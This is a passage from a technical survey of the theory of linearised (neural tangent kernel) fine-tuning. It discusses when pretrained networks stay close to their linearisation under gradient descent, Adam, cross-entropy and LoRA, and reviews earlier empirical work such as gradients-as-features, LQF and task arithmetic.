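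For networks trained from scratch, Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path of the linearised model if the hidden layers are wide enough and the learning rate is below a threshold. With m units per hidden layer, the distance between the two paths is of order 1/√m. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel shrank with width, at a rate closer to 1/m than to 1/√m.

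Liu and colleagues explain this with a network that has one hidden layer and a single number x as input:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx).

The output weights vᵢ are fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ, which are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gradient has m entries of order 1/√m, so its squared length is a sum of m terms of order 1/m and does not shrink with width. For x = 1, the squared length is about 0.46.

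The Hessian, by contrast, is diagonal, because each wᵢ appears in only one term of the sum. Its spectral norm is therefore its largest entry in absolute value rather than a sum over entries, and is at most 0.77/√m. For one example with R0 = 1, and with the gradient at θ0 in place of L, κ is at most 0.17 for 100 units and 0.017 for 10,000.

Deeper networks follow the same pattern. The size of the gradient depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden units, while the size of the Hessian depends on that vector's largest entry. In a wide random network the output depends a little on every unit, so the length stays of order 1 and the largest entry is about 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

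As the width m grows, the bound (β/2)d² on the gap between a network and its linearisation shrinks because β does. Each weight moves by only about 1/√m, but an exact fit still requires a total distance d of at least R0/L, which does not shrink with width. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the common explanation that the weights of a wide network hardly move.

### Architectures where width does not help

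If the output layer is non-linear, Liu and colleagues show that the Hessian does not vanish with width. Suppose the network's output is φ(f), where f is a wide network of the kind above. The chain rule gives its Hessian as

φ′(f)∇²f + φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ.

Increasing the width shrinks the first term but not the second, whose norm is |φ″(f)|·‖∇f‖². For φ = tanh and f = 0.5, the ratio β/L² at θ0 tends to |φ″|/φ′² ≈ 1.18 as the width grows, so κ stays near 1.18 times R0. A classifier's softmax probabilities can therefore stay nonlinear in the weights even when the scores that enter the softmax become linear.

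A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network has a similar effect, even if that layer is linear. If the layer has only one unit, the output's derivative with respect to that unit is of order 1. The network then resembles the product uv, with a wide network in place of each factor.

Training can succeed without near-linearity, though. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a non-linear output and prove that gradient descent fits them, although the kernel changes substantially during training.

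### Why pretrained weights are different

The argument requires the output to depend about equally on all the units, which it does at the start of pretraining because the weights are random. In Sun and Raskutti's proof, the derivatives passed back through a layer of independent Gaussian weights are Gaussian, so none is likely to be much larger than the rest.

Pretraining removes that guarantee, because it adjusts the weights to the data and to each other. As an extreme case, suppose pretraining also trains the output weights of the tanh network, raising one to √m and reducing the others to zero. The output is then tanh(w₁x), so the network is as curved with 10,000 units as with one.

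How far pretraining moves a network from its random initialisation depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Under some scalings the gradients stay fixed in the wide limit, while under others the network still learns features, meaning that its hidden representations and gradients change by an amount that does not vanish. Malladi and colleagues analyse the "maximal update" scaling, in which every layer changes as much as it can without making the outputs diverge. A single pretraining step then changes each input weight by an amount comparable to its starting size.

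Malladi and colleagues consider fixed gradients unrealistic for the pretraining of large models. They also point out that, in terms of scaling with width, fine-tuning just continues pretraining. If the network learned features during pretraining, it will also learn them during fine-tuning unless something else about fine-tuning is different.

### When pretraining has nearly solved the task

For Malladi and colleagues, the difference is the size of the error. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which for the squared loss is 2(f(x) − y). They call a downstream task "natural" if χ at the pretrained model tends to zero on every example as the width grows, with the pretraining data, optimiser and rest of the architecture held fixed. For the squared loss and a fixed training set, R0 then tends to zero.

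Their theorem states that fine-tuning on a natural task meets both of their conditions for kernel behaviour as width goes to infinity. The first condition, that each step changes the output by the amount the gradient predicts, would hold trivially if both sides went to zero, so they divide both sides by the largest initial χ.

The proof first shows that χ stays as small as it was at the start, for any number of steps that does not grow with the width. This holds because each step changes the output by an amount proportional to χ, and the loss has a bounded second derivative. The proof then shows that training with a small χ is equivalent to training with an ordinary χ and a learning rate reduced by the same factor. By an earlier result of Greg Yang and Edward Hu, a wide network trained with such a reduced rate is in the kernel regime.

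In a linear network with three weight matrices, the last of them frozen, one gradient step changes the output by first-order terms that scale as χ and a single second-order term that scales as χ². The uv model behaves the same way. Starting from u = v = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 and χ = −1, one step raises the output by 0.2 to first order and by another 0.01 from curvature, which is 5% of the first-order change. With χ = −0.1, the changes are 0.02 and 0.0001, and the share falls to 0.5%.

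The theorem does not require the pretrained network to have low curvature, and it still applies if the network learned features during pretraining. Fine-tuning becomes linear because the pretrained network has already learned most of what the task requires.

The main weakness of the assumption is that, taken literally, it implies that a sufficiently wide pretrained model solves the task before fine-tuning. The theorem then describes how the last small errors disappear. It does not estimate the gap at a particular width.

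Malladi and colleagues treat the prompt as part of the task, so classifying film reviews can be natural with one prompt and not with another. For example, one can append "It was" and a blank to each review, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. The task is then a special case of the word prediction the model was trained to do in pretraining, so a wider model should do it better.

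The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer with random weights. The initial predictions are then random no matter how good the pretrained network is, so χ cannot vanish and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also assumes that the outputs stay bounded as the width grows. With cross-entropy and hard labels, this assumption conflicts with naturalness, because χ can approach zero only if the outputs grow without limit.

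The evidence for naturalness is also limited. Malladi and colleagues compared the average χ in two RoBERTa language models, of widths 768 and 1,024, on nine prompted tasks. It was lower in the wider model on four tasks, higher on three and the same on two, and it was never below 0.25. The wider model also has twice as many layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

### When pretraining was itself nearly linear

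Sun and Raskutti drop the assumption that the task is natural. Their early-stopping result relies on a theorem that the fine-tuned transformer equals its linearisation around the pretrained weights plus an error, the same-parameter gap, of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to 1/m, a smooth activation function, and a kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalues in the wide limit. The only condition on pretraining is that it started from Gaussian random weights, which seems harmless.

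The proof has four steps.

1. Near random weights, the gradient matrix is bounded and changes smoothly. In the units used here, L is of order √m and β is also of order √m, up to logarithms.
2. Pretraining moves the weights a total distance of order 1/√m.
3. A small ball around the pretrained weights therefore lies inside a slightly larger ball around the random ones, so the same constants hold there.
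4. Fine-tuning also moves the weights a distance of order 1/√m, and the gap bound (β/2)d² is of order √m · (1/√m)² = 1/√m.

These constants differ from those in the tanh example, where β shrank and d did not, because the factor 1/√m is now in the initial weights instead of in front of the sum. In both cases, κ is of order 1/√m.

The second step of the proof restricts the theorem to networks whose pretraining was itself nearly linear. It applies the argument for training from scratch to pretraining, which shows that the kernel changes by only about 1/√m during pretraining. Under the maximal update scaling, however, one pretraining step moves the input weights a distance of order √m, which is m times as far as the proof allows.

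If pretraining barely changes the kernel, fine-tuning uses nearly the same kernel as training from random initialisation would. Pretraining can still help by providing a better starting function, which lowers R0, but it cannot provide better features.

Sun and Raskutti also prove a version with a new random output layer, a case Malladi and colleagues have to exclude. In this case, pretraining no longer provides even a better starting function. Malladi and colleagues cite Yang and Hu's result that if pretraining was in the kernel regime, fine-tuning with a new output layer is equivalent, in the wide limit, to training on the new task from scratch.

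The second step is also hard to reconcile with the size of real pretraining datasets. It requires the kernel matrix on the pretraining data to have a positive smallest eigenvalue, which is impossible when there are more predictions than weights. GPT-Neo, the language model in Sun and Raskutti's experiments, has 1.3 billion weights and was pretrained on 825 gibibytes of text, which is roughly 200 billion predictions at about four bytes per token.

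Those experiments compute the pretrained model's kernel on 100 examples per task and find that tasks whose eigenvalues decay faster need less training data. They do not test the step, but one could do so by comparing this kernel with that of the same architecture at random weights, since the theory predicts that the two nearly agree.

### The attention scaling

The theorem also assumes a modified form of attention. A standard transformer divides the dot product of a query and a key by √d, where d is the dimension of these vectors, before applying softmax. Sun and Raskutti divide by d instead. The first step of their proof needs this change because the bound on the sensitivity of the scores to the weights would otherwise grow like √m.

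Dividing attention scores by d instead of √d has a large effect at random weights. The dot product of two independent random d-dimensional vectors with entries of order 1 is typically of order √d. Dividing by √d gives scores of order 1, so the softmax can give some positions more weight than others. Dividing by d gives scores of order 1/√d, which makes the attention weights almost equal.

For example, suppose the raw scores of two positions differ by √d. With the standard scaling, one position gets 2.72 times the attention weight of the other, whatever d is. With the scaling in the theorem, the ratio is 1.09 for d = 128 and 1.016 for d = 4,096.

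Within the range of the theorem, the attention weights of a wide network stay almost equal throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The scores change by at most a constant times the distance that the network's weights move, and that distance is of order 1/√m. This describes language models poorly, because they learn which earlier words to attend to.

### How the scale of the weights decides between the regimes

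Anguita and colleagues study diagonal linear networks in which pretraining does learn features. Fine-tuning these networks is close to kernel regression when the weights are large, and favours sparse fits, with few non-zero coefficients, when the weights are small. An exact formula shows how the relevant scale depends on pretraining.

Gradient flow selects the perfect fit that minimises a sum of penalties, one for each coefficient z. The penalty is about z²/(2s) when |z| is much smaller than a scale s, and grows almost linearly in |z| when |z| is much larger. The scale is

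s = 2c(1 + ω)(1 + √(1 + (a/c)²)) + γ²,

where a is the value that pretraining learned for this coefficient and γ is the size of the new output weights. The absolute scale c is the sum of the squares of the two layers' weights before pretraining. The relative scale ω runs from −1, where all the initial weight is in the output layer, to 1, where it is all in the first layer.

The table shows how fast the penalty grows for c = 0.001, γ = 0 and a final coefficient of 3.16. An order of 2 means the penalty grows like a square, and an order of 1 means it grows like an absolute value.

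| Relative scale ω | Order if pretraining learned a = 3.16 | Order if pretraining learned a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.89 | 1.14 |
| −0.99 | 1.23 | 1.09 |

With ω = 1 or 0, fine-tuning is close to linear only in the coefficients that pretraining used. With ω close to −1, it is far from linear in every coefficient, because the first-layer weights remain small even after pretraining and fine-tuning has to change them a lot.

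When c or γ is very large, s is about the same for every coefficient. Fine-tuning is then linear, but its kernel does not depend on pretraining. This is the counterpart of the setting Sun and Raskutti analyse. When c is small and ω is near 1, fine-tuning is also nearly linear, but s is about 4|a|, so the penalty is lighter on coefficients that were large in pretraining. Linear fine-tuning can therefore use pretrained features, provided that pretraining itself was not linear.

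Anguita and colleagues measure a network's dependence on pretraining by a number between −1 (strongest) and 0 (none). They prove that this number plus the order of the penalty always lies between 1 and 2, so a network cannot have both the strongest dependence on pretraining and the strongest preference for sparse solutions.

They also predict the error on new data, using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. The predictions match simulations of the same networks. To check a deeper network, they pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and starting with larger weights throughout the network reduced it, though the ordering was not always consistent between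 individual settings.

### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task that a linearised model cannot solve. The labels are a sum of M + 1 ReLU units applied to Gaussian inputs of dimension D. The pretrained network has learned M of these units exactly. Its last hidden unit starts in a random direction with a very small length ε.

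The output weights train infinitely faster than the hidden weights, so they are always the best fit to the current hidden units. With these learning rates, each hidden unit keeps its length, and its direction turns at a rate proportional to one over the length squared. If the new unit has length ε = 0.01, it responds to the loss gradient 10,000 times faster than a pretrained unit of length 1. In the limit of small ε, only the new unit turns.

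Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with unlimited data and orthogonal features, the new unit converges to the missing feature with high probability over its random starting direction. This takes time proportional to M if D is at least a constant times M². With limited data, a number of examples proportional to D is enough, however many features pretraining has already learned, but that number is not enough to learn the whole function from random weights.

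The linearised model fails because it fixes the half-space in which each ReLU unit is active. The new unit's half-space is random, and no combination of the fixed half-spaces reproduces a ReLU unit that is active on a different one. Fine-tuning preserves the pretrained features, but the network as a whole is far from its linearisation.

The network learns a new feature even though its hidden weights barely move, so measuring the distance they travel would not reveal the change. The new unit's hidden weight vector has length ε throughout, so it ends at most 2ε from where it began, and its output weight grows to about 1/ε to compensate.

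The result depends on the separate learning rates. According to Boursier and Flammarion, training all layers at the same rate in this setting can substantially alter the pretrained features and make the network generalise worse. Fitting the output weights first and then fine-tuning everything does not reach zero test error either. The output weights that fit best before the network has learned the missing feature are not the correct ones, because they partly compensate for that feature's absence.

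## Adam, cross-entropy and low-rank adapters

The bounds so far apply to gradient flow on the squared loss, with the network's weights trained directly. People who fine-tune language models mostly use the Adam optimiser, the cross-entropy loss and LoRA, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use all three in their experiments. Each of these changes invalidates some of the bounds but not others.

### Steps that do not shrink with the error

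Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by the learning rate η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient stays roughly constant, this ratio is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so the weight moves by about η per step whether the error is large or small.

The distance bounds 2LR0t and R0√t therefore fail, because they assume the weights move at a speed equal to the gradient's norm. If each of p weights moves by η, one step has length η√p. For RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, that length is 0.11 when η = 10⁻⁵. A better pretrained model, with a smaller R0, does not shorten the step.

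The bounds on the same-parameter gap and the kernel drift still hold with Adam, because they depend only on where the weights are. In the uv example, an optimiser that moves both weights by η per step follows the same line u = v as gradient flow, so the gap is the same when the output reaches the label.

The effect of a penalty depends on how the optimiser applies it. If the penalty is part of the loss that the optimiser differentiates, and each weight moves at unit speed against the sign of its gradient, the penalised loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. It therefore cannot rise, and the distance limit R0√(2/λ) still holds.

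Rahimi Afzal and colleagues instead apply the pull towards θ0 as a separate step after the optimiser's. A weight then stops moving away from θ0 only when the pull matches a full optimiser step, at a distance of 1/λ, so the limit for the whole vector of p trainable weights is √p/λ. With λ = 5 and about 37,000 trainable weights, this limit is 38, but in their CoLA experiment with this λ the vector moved only 0.4.

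In an appendix, they argue that their bounds extend to stochastic optimisers through standard results that link the trajectories. These results typically need strong convexity and gradient noise with bounded variance. The argument may work for mini-batch gradient descent, but Adam takes a different path from gradient descent even without noise.

### A kernel made from signs

Malladi and colleagues derive the kernel for Adam early in training. With a small learning rate η, the weights have barely moved, so the gradients in Adam's running averages are nearly equal. Adam then reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient.

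Take a step on a single example x′, and let χ again be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The gradient is χ∇f(x′), and its sign is sign(χ) times sign(∇f(x′)), entry by entry. If the gradients of the network stay at their values at θ0, the output on x changes by −η sign(χ) k±(x, x′), where

k±(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·sign(∇f(x′; θ0)).

The sign-based kernel k± is not symmetric. Suppose a model is exactly linear in two weights, with gradient (3, 1) on input x₁ and (1, −2) on input x₂. The tangent kernel between the two inputs is 1 in either order, but k±(x₁, x₂) = 2 and k±(x₂, x₁) = −1. A sign-based step that raises the output on x₂ therefore also raises it on x₁, while one that raises the output on x₁ lowers it on x₂.

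Ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues use a special solver for the asymmetric one. They also try a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients, which is easier to solve but is not the kernel that the training dynamics produce.

The choice of optimiser also affects the trained model's predictions. Suppose the two-weight model is trained on x₁ until its output there has risen by 4. Gradient descent moves the weights by (1.2, 0.4) and raises the output on x₂ by 0.4, while sign descent moves them by (1, 1) and lowers the output on x₂ by 1. Regression with the ordinary tangent kernel therefore gets the direction of the change under sign descent wrong, even though the linearisation is exact.

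The theorem behind the sign-based kernel assumes kernel behaviour and then identifies the kernel. To show that fine-tuning on a natural task has kernel behaviour under sign descent too, Malladi and colleagues also assume that the learning rate is smaller than in pretraining by the same factor as the largest χ at the start of fine-tuning. Gradient descent doesn't need this adjustment because its steps are already proportional to χ. They note that the best learning rate for fine-tuning is smaller in practice, but this is weaker than the proportionality they assume.

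### Batches of more than one example

The sign-based kernel works because the sign of a product is the product of the signs. This reasoning does not extend to batches of several examples, because the optimiser adds up their gradients before taking the sign, and the sign of a sum cannot generally be found from the signs of its terms.

In the two-weight model, suppose the batch contains both examples and χ = 1 on each. The summed gradient is (4, −1) and its sign is (1, −1), so a step lowers the output by 2η on x₁ and by 3η on x₂. If χ on x₂ is 0.4 instead, the sum is (3.4, 0.2) and its sign is (1, 1), so the step lowers the output on x₁ by 4η and raises it on x₂ by η. Multiplying the vector of χ values by a fixed matrix cannot produce these changes, because doubling every χ would double the product but leaves the step unchanged. Multiplying the signs of χ by a fixed matrix cannot either, because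 the signs are the same in both cases and the output changes differ.

Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, prove the general version for infinitely wide networks with random initial weights. In the scaling where gradient descent would give a constant kernel, the parameter gradients stay effectively constant under Adam too. But the change in the outputs is a nonlinear function of the errors, and under Adam it also depends on the errors from all earlier steps, through the running averages.

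Malladi and colleagues summarise this work as showing that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training, when batches are large. This summary is slightly imprecise because, with more than one example in a batch, the nonlinearity is present from the first step. Later steps add the dependence on history.

In this limit, the network still behaves like a model that is linear in its weights and trained with Adam, and the training problem is still convex if the loss is convex. But training is no longer equivalent to kernel regression, so the closed-form predictions no longer apply.

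Yang and Littwin show that wide networks can be in either a feature-learning regime or a kernel-like one under Adam, as under gradient descent, so Adam's large effective steps do not rule out the lazy regime. However, with the usual initialisation and the largest stable learning rate, an increasingly wide network trained from scratch is in the kernel regime under gradient descent and in the feature-learning regime under Adam.

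### Cross-entropy without a finite minimum

For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a single score f, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). No finite score minimises this loss, so the weights never converge if the linearised model can classify every training example correctly.

The simplest case with cross-entropy loss is the model f = θ, with θ0 = 0 and label 1. Gradient flow gives θ + e^θ = t + 1, so θ is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. θ grows slowly but eventually leaves any ball around its starting point. The curvature of the loss falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.001 by t = 1,000.

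A constant penalty restores a bound on the distance. Let C be the cross-entropy summed over the training set and C0 its value at θ0. As with the squared loss, gradient flow cannot raise the penalised loss above its starting value, here C0, so

d ≤ √(2C0/λ).

In the one-weight example with λ = 0.01, the limit is 11.8 and the weight actually stops at 3.36.

The like-for-like comparison between two penalised models also carries over. For each example, χ² is at most the loss on that example, so the vector of all the χ values has norm at most √C0 throughout training. The gradient therefore pushes the weights at a speed of at most L√C0, and d is at most L√C0/λ. In the equation for the difference between the two sets of weights, the term that pulled them together under the squared loss becomes J0ᵀ times a difference of χ values. This still cannot push them apart, because the derivative of a convex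 loss never falls as the score rises. With 1/4 as the largest curvature of the loss, the same steps as before give, at all times,

‖f(θ(t)) − g(z(t))‖ ≤ (βL²C0/λ²)(3/2 + L²/(8λ)),

provided L and β hold within a distance L√C0/λ of θ0. Like the squared-loss version, this is a calculation and not a published theorem.

None of this holds under the selective rule that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use in their experiments. Under gradient flow, that rule rarely applies the penalty. In the one-weight example it never does, and the weight grows without limit.

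Another way to get a finite minimum is label smoothing, which the all-time theorem of Plenk and colleagues allows for.

### Is cross-entropy like the squared loss near the labels?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues offer a reason why a theory for the squared loss should describe experiments with cross-entropy. Minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When two distributions are close, the divergence is approximately a weighted squared distance between them, so they conclude that the two losses behave alike when accuracy is high.

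The approximation requires the label to give every class a positive probability, but hard labels give all but one class a probability of zero. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε, the cross-entropy is about ε, while the squared distance between the two distributions is 2ε². The ratio of the two losses therefore grows as the model approaches the labels, from 50 at ε = 0.01 to 500 at ε = 0.001.

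When the model's score f is near 0, the cross-entropy for a label y = ±1 is close to a squared loss. It equals (f − 2y)²/8 plus a constant, up to an error of about f⁴/192. While scores are small, training therefore resembles squared-loss training towards targets of ±2. The resemblance ends as the scores approach those targets, because squared-loss training would stop there and cross-entropy training continues past them.

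The argument does hold for smoothed labels. If the label gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss has a minimum at a score of 2.2, where its curvature is 0.09.

It also applies to the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of its linearisation, which Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report as one measure of the gap. But the weight on the squared difference in scores is very small when both models are confident. For example, scores of 4 and 6 differ by 2, yet the KL divergence between the corresponding probabilities is only 0.02.

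### LoRA multiplies two trainable matrices

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W0 and replaces it with

W = W0 + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scale. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. Training starts with a random A, called A0, and with B = 0, so that the network initially equals the pretrained one.

Assume that the network is exactly linear in W. Let G(x) be the gradient of the output on x with respect to W, and write ⟨·,·⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of two matrices. Then

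f(x) = f₀(x) + s⟨G(x), BA⟩,

where f₀ is the pretrained network. The gradient with respect to B is sG(x)Aᵀ, and the gradient with respect to A is sBᵀG(x), which is zero at the start. The initial kernel therefore involves only B:

k(x, x′) = s²⟨G(x)A0ᵀ, G(x′)A0ᵀ⟩.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compute the kernel with respect to both factors, but half of those weights contribute nothing to it.

The linearised model keeps A at A0. The same-parameter gap is

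f(x) − g(x) = s⟨G(x), B(A − A0)⟩,

which is not zero unless A stays fixed or moves only in ways that do not affect the output. LoRA thus has a positive smoothness constant β even if the underlying network has none. The general bounds still apply, with A and B as the trainable weights and with an L and β that include this product.

For one training example whose gradient matrix is an outer product of size γ, the relative scale works out at

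κ = R0/(sγ‖A0q‖²),

where q is the unit vector along which G(x) acts on the layer's input. On average, ‖A0q‖² equals the rank times the variance of the entries of A0. Doubling the rank, the scale s or that variance therefore halves κ.

For a model with one weight in each factor, the table shows the same-parameter gap when the model's output reaches the label, as a fraction of the initial error.

| κ | Gradient flow | Sign descent |
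|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% |
| 10 | 69% | 73% |

Under gradient flow the gap is small at first because the gradient for A is proportional to B, so A hardly moves until B has grown. For small κ the relative gap is about κ²/2. With sign descent this delay lasts only one step. A doesn't move at the first step, where its gradient is exactly zero, but from the second step on it moves as fast as B. Adam behaves in much the same way, so a LoRA run with Adam can leave the kernel regime at a κ where gradient descent would stay in it.

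### When the random factor is enough

Malladi and colleagues prove that if ordinary fine-tuning with gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA fine-tuning does too, with nearly the same kernel if the rank is large enough. The kernels are close because G(x)A0ᵀ is a random projection of G(x) at the start of training, and random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma).

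The required rank can be large. If G(x) is a single outer product, a diagonal entry of the kernel is typically off by a fraction √(2/rank), which is 50% at rank 8 and 10% at rank 200. Some of this error averages out when gradients combine many words and layers.

Malladi and colleagues choose a rank proportional to the network's width, with random entries of order one over the square root of the width, so that their theorem covers LoRA on natural tasks. This keeps ‖A0q‖² constant as the network grows. With a fixed rank, ‖A0q‖² would shrink inversely with the width, and κ would rise if γ and s stayed the same.

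They consider their result on LoRA's kernel meaningful only for prompted fine-tuning with gradient descent. The projection argument would not carry over directly to sign descent, because taking signs does not commute with a random projection.

### When both factors learn

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, object that this analysis leaves A essentially untrained and so misses the features it could learn. They assume that the network is linear in W, mainly because of the experiments by Malladi and colleagues, but keep the product BA, so the kernel for A and B can change by any amount. As a result, the loss is no longer convex, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck.

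Their first theorem concerns the linearised network without LoRA, with N examples and K outputs per example. If the loss has a minimum, some weight change that reaches it has a rank satisfying

rank × (rank + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

The restriction to low rank therefore need not increase the training loss. Their second theorem applies once the rank is large enough to violate this inequality. If one adds a small random term to the loss, then with probability 1 every point where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards is a global minimum. If gradient descent from a random start converges, it almost surely converges to such a point. The added term can be arbitrarily small, but the theorem does not cover ordinary LoRA training, which has no such term.

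For 32 examples and two classes, KN is 64 and a rank of 11 is enough. For 10,000 examples, meeting the condition takes a rank of 200, far above the 8 that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use. The condition is sufficient, and a lower rank may also work.

Jang and colleagues also explain that ordinary weight decay on LoRA favours low-rank changes. Penalising the squares of all entries of A and B is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of BA. A penalty on distance from the starting point instead holds A near its random initial value, which favours the kernel regime. They show that with weight decay of a suitable strength, and again with the small random term, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N.

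They trained linearised versions of pretrained language, image and speech models, so the experiments do not test whether real networks are linear in W. At the ranks they tried, LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, but it took longer at lower ranks. They suspect that a low rank creates plateaus or saddle points that slow gradient descent.

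## Earlier work that assumed closeness

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues present their penalty as the remedy for a weakness in earlier papers on linearised fine-tuning, which they say "only hypothesize that the model will remain close to the pretrained model" and never quantify the gap. They name Mu, Liang and Li's *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning* (2020), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard's *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), and *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*. They make a similar complaint about Jang and colleagues, who assumed linearity on the basis of experiments by Malladi and colleagues.

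The complaint is mostly accurate, but it only matters where a result depends on the fine-tuned network staying close to its linearisation. A linearised model that is itself trained and deployed only needs to be accurate, but one used to forecast ordinary fine-tuning must agree with the fine-tuned network, at least in the quantity being forecast.

### Gradients as features

Mu and colleagues adapt a pretrained image network in two stages. They first train a new final linear layer on the network's last activations a(x). Then they compute J₂(x), the gradient of the class scores with respect to the weights of the top layers, and fit a linear model to both:

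g(x) = w₁ᵀa(x) + J₂(x)w₂.

If w₁ is the final layer and w₂ is the change in the top layers, this is exactly the first-order expansion of the network in those weights. With Jacobian–vector products, training takes roughly twice as much compute as fine-tuning the same layers.

With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the linear model had a mean average precision of 84.95 on the VOC07 object dataset and 66.45 on COCO2014, while fine-tuning the same top layers gave 84.14 and 63.43. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on jigsaw puzzles, fine-tuning did clearly better, scoring 67.88 against the linear model's 61.70 on VOC07 and 52.66 against 45.62 on COCO2014. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the pretraining task has in common with the new one.

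They also use the comparison with fine-tuning to assess whether the linear approximation is valid. It is a poor test, because a linear model that beats the fine-tuned network by three points is as clearly making different predictions as one that loses by seven. One pattern does hint at curvature. On CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained as part of a generative model, fine-tuning's lead grew from 1.3 points with one trainable convolutional layer to 2.4 with two and 2.9 with three.

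Mu and colleagues give two reasons to expect closeness. The first is that a pretrained network is near a good solution and its outputs are stable under small changes in the weights. But linearity requires a small β, and stable outputs only imply a small L. For example, the output of sin(100w)/100 never varies by more than 0.02, yet its gradient changes sign when w moves from 0 to 0.03. The second reason is that the known theorems need less width when the data are well structured, and the frozen bottom layers may provide that structure. However, those theorems assume random starting weights, which a pretrained network does not have.

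### Linear quadratic fine-tuning

On ten image datasets, Achille and colleagues found that the method of Mu and colleagues had a median test error 47% higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF), which combines three changes to that method, cut the excess to 12%.

- **Squared loss instead of cross-entropy.** The linearised output is a sum over tens of millions of weights, with no normalisation layer to keep it bounded. It can saturate the softmax, after which only the last layer learns effectively.
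- **Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU.** A ReLU unit that is inactive at θ0 passes no gradient, and the linearised model uses the gradient at θ0 forever. Leaky ReLU lets some gradient through.
- **Preconditioning.** LQF multiplies each step by an approximate inverse of the loss curvature, using a method called K-FAC, so that learning is not too slow in flat directions.

The condition number of the loss Hessian fell from 1,482 to 180 in an ordinary fine-tuning run, so Achille and colleagues argue that an ordinary network needs no preconditioning. The fall is also evidence that the network didn't stay close to its linearisation, because the squared loss of a linearised model has a constant Hessian. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they fine-tuned the ordinary networks with cross-entropy, whose curvature changes with the network's outputs even if the kernel doesn't change.

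LQF also multiplies the target labels by 15. This is harmless in a linear model, but in an ordinary network with small initial outputs, the same scaling would make R0, and therefore κ, about 15 times larger. It has the opposite effect to the output scaling that Chizat and colleagues use to induce lazy training.

The table gives test errors in per cent. The last column follows from these errors alone, because the share of test examples on which two classifiers disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum.

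| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Method of Mu and colleagues | Test images on which LQF and ordinary fine-tuning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 0.4% to 28.6% |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 0.2% to 41.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 1.4% to 26.2% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 4.4% to 43.6% |
| Aircrafts | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 20.0% to 49.0% |
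| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 17.5% to 36.7% |

Nearly equal accuracy, as on MIT-67, is therefore weak evidence that the predictions agree. On aircraft and cars the predictions certainly differ, though some of the difference may come from the changed loss and activation function. Achille and colleagues expect a linearised model to do worse on tasks far from its pretraining, and aircraft and cars are the farthest from ImageNet in their list. With only a few images per class, LQF was usually better than ordinary fine-tuning.

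### Merging and editing models

Task arithmetic edits a model by adding and subtracting task vectors. The task vector τ for a task is the fine-tuned weights minus θ0. Adding several task vectors to θ0 should produce one model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one should remove an ability. In practice, the vectors interfere with one another.

For the linearised model, the effects of two task vectors on the outputs add exactly:

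g(θ0 + τ₁ + τ₂) − g(θ0) = J0τ₁ + J0τ₂.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic works better with linearised models, especially when the model is linearised both in training and in use. They attribute the benefit to weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the outputs only on inputs from its own task. Linearity does not guarantee this, because τ₂ could still change the outputs on task 1's inputs through J0. They measure disentanglement by how often the predicted class on one task's inputs changes when the other task vector is added. These results do not require the linearised model to match an ordinary network.

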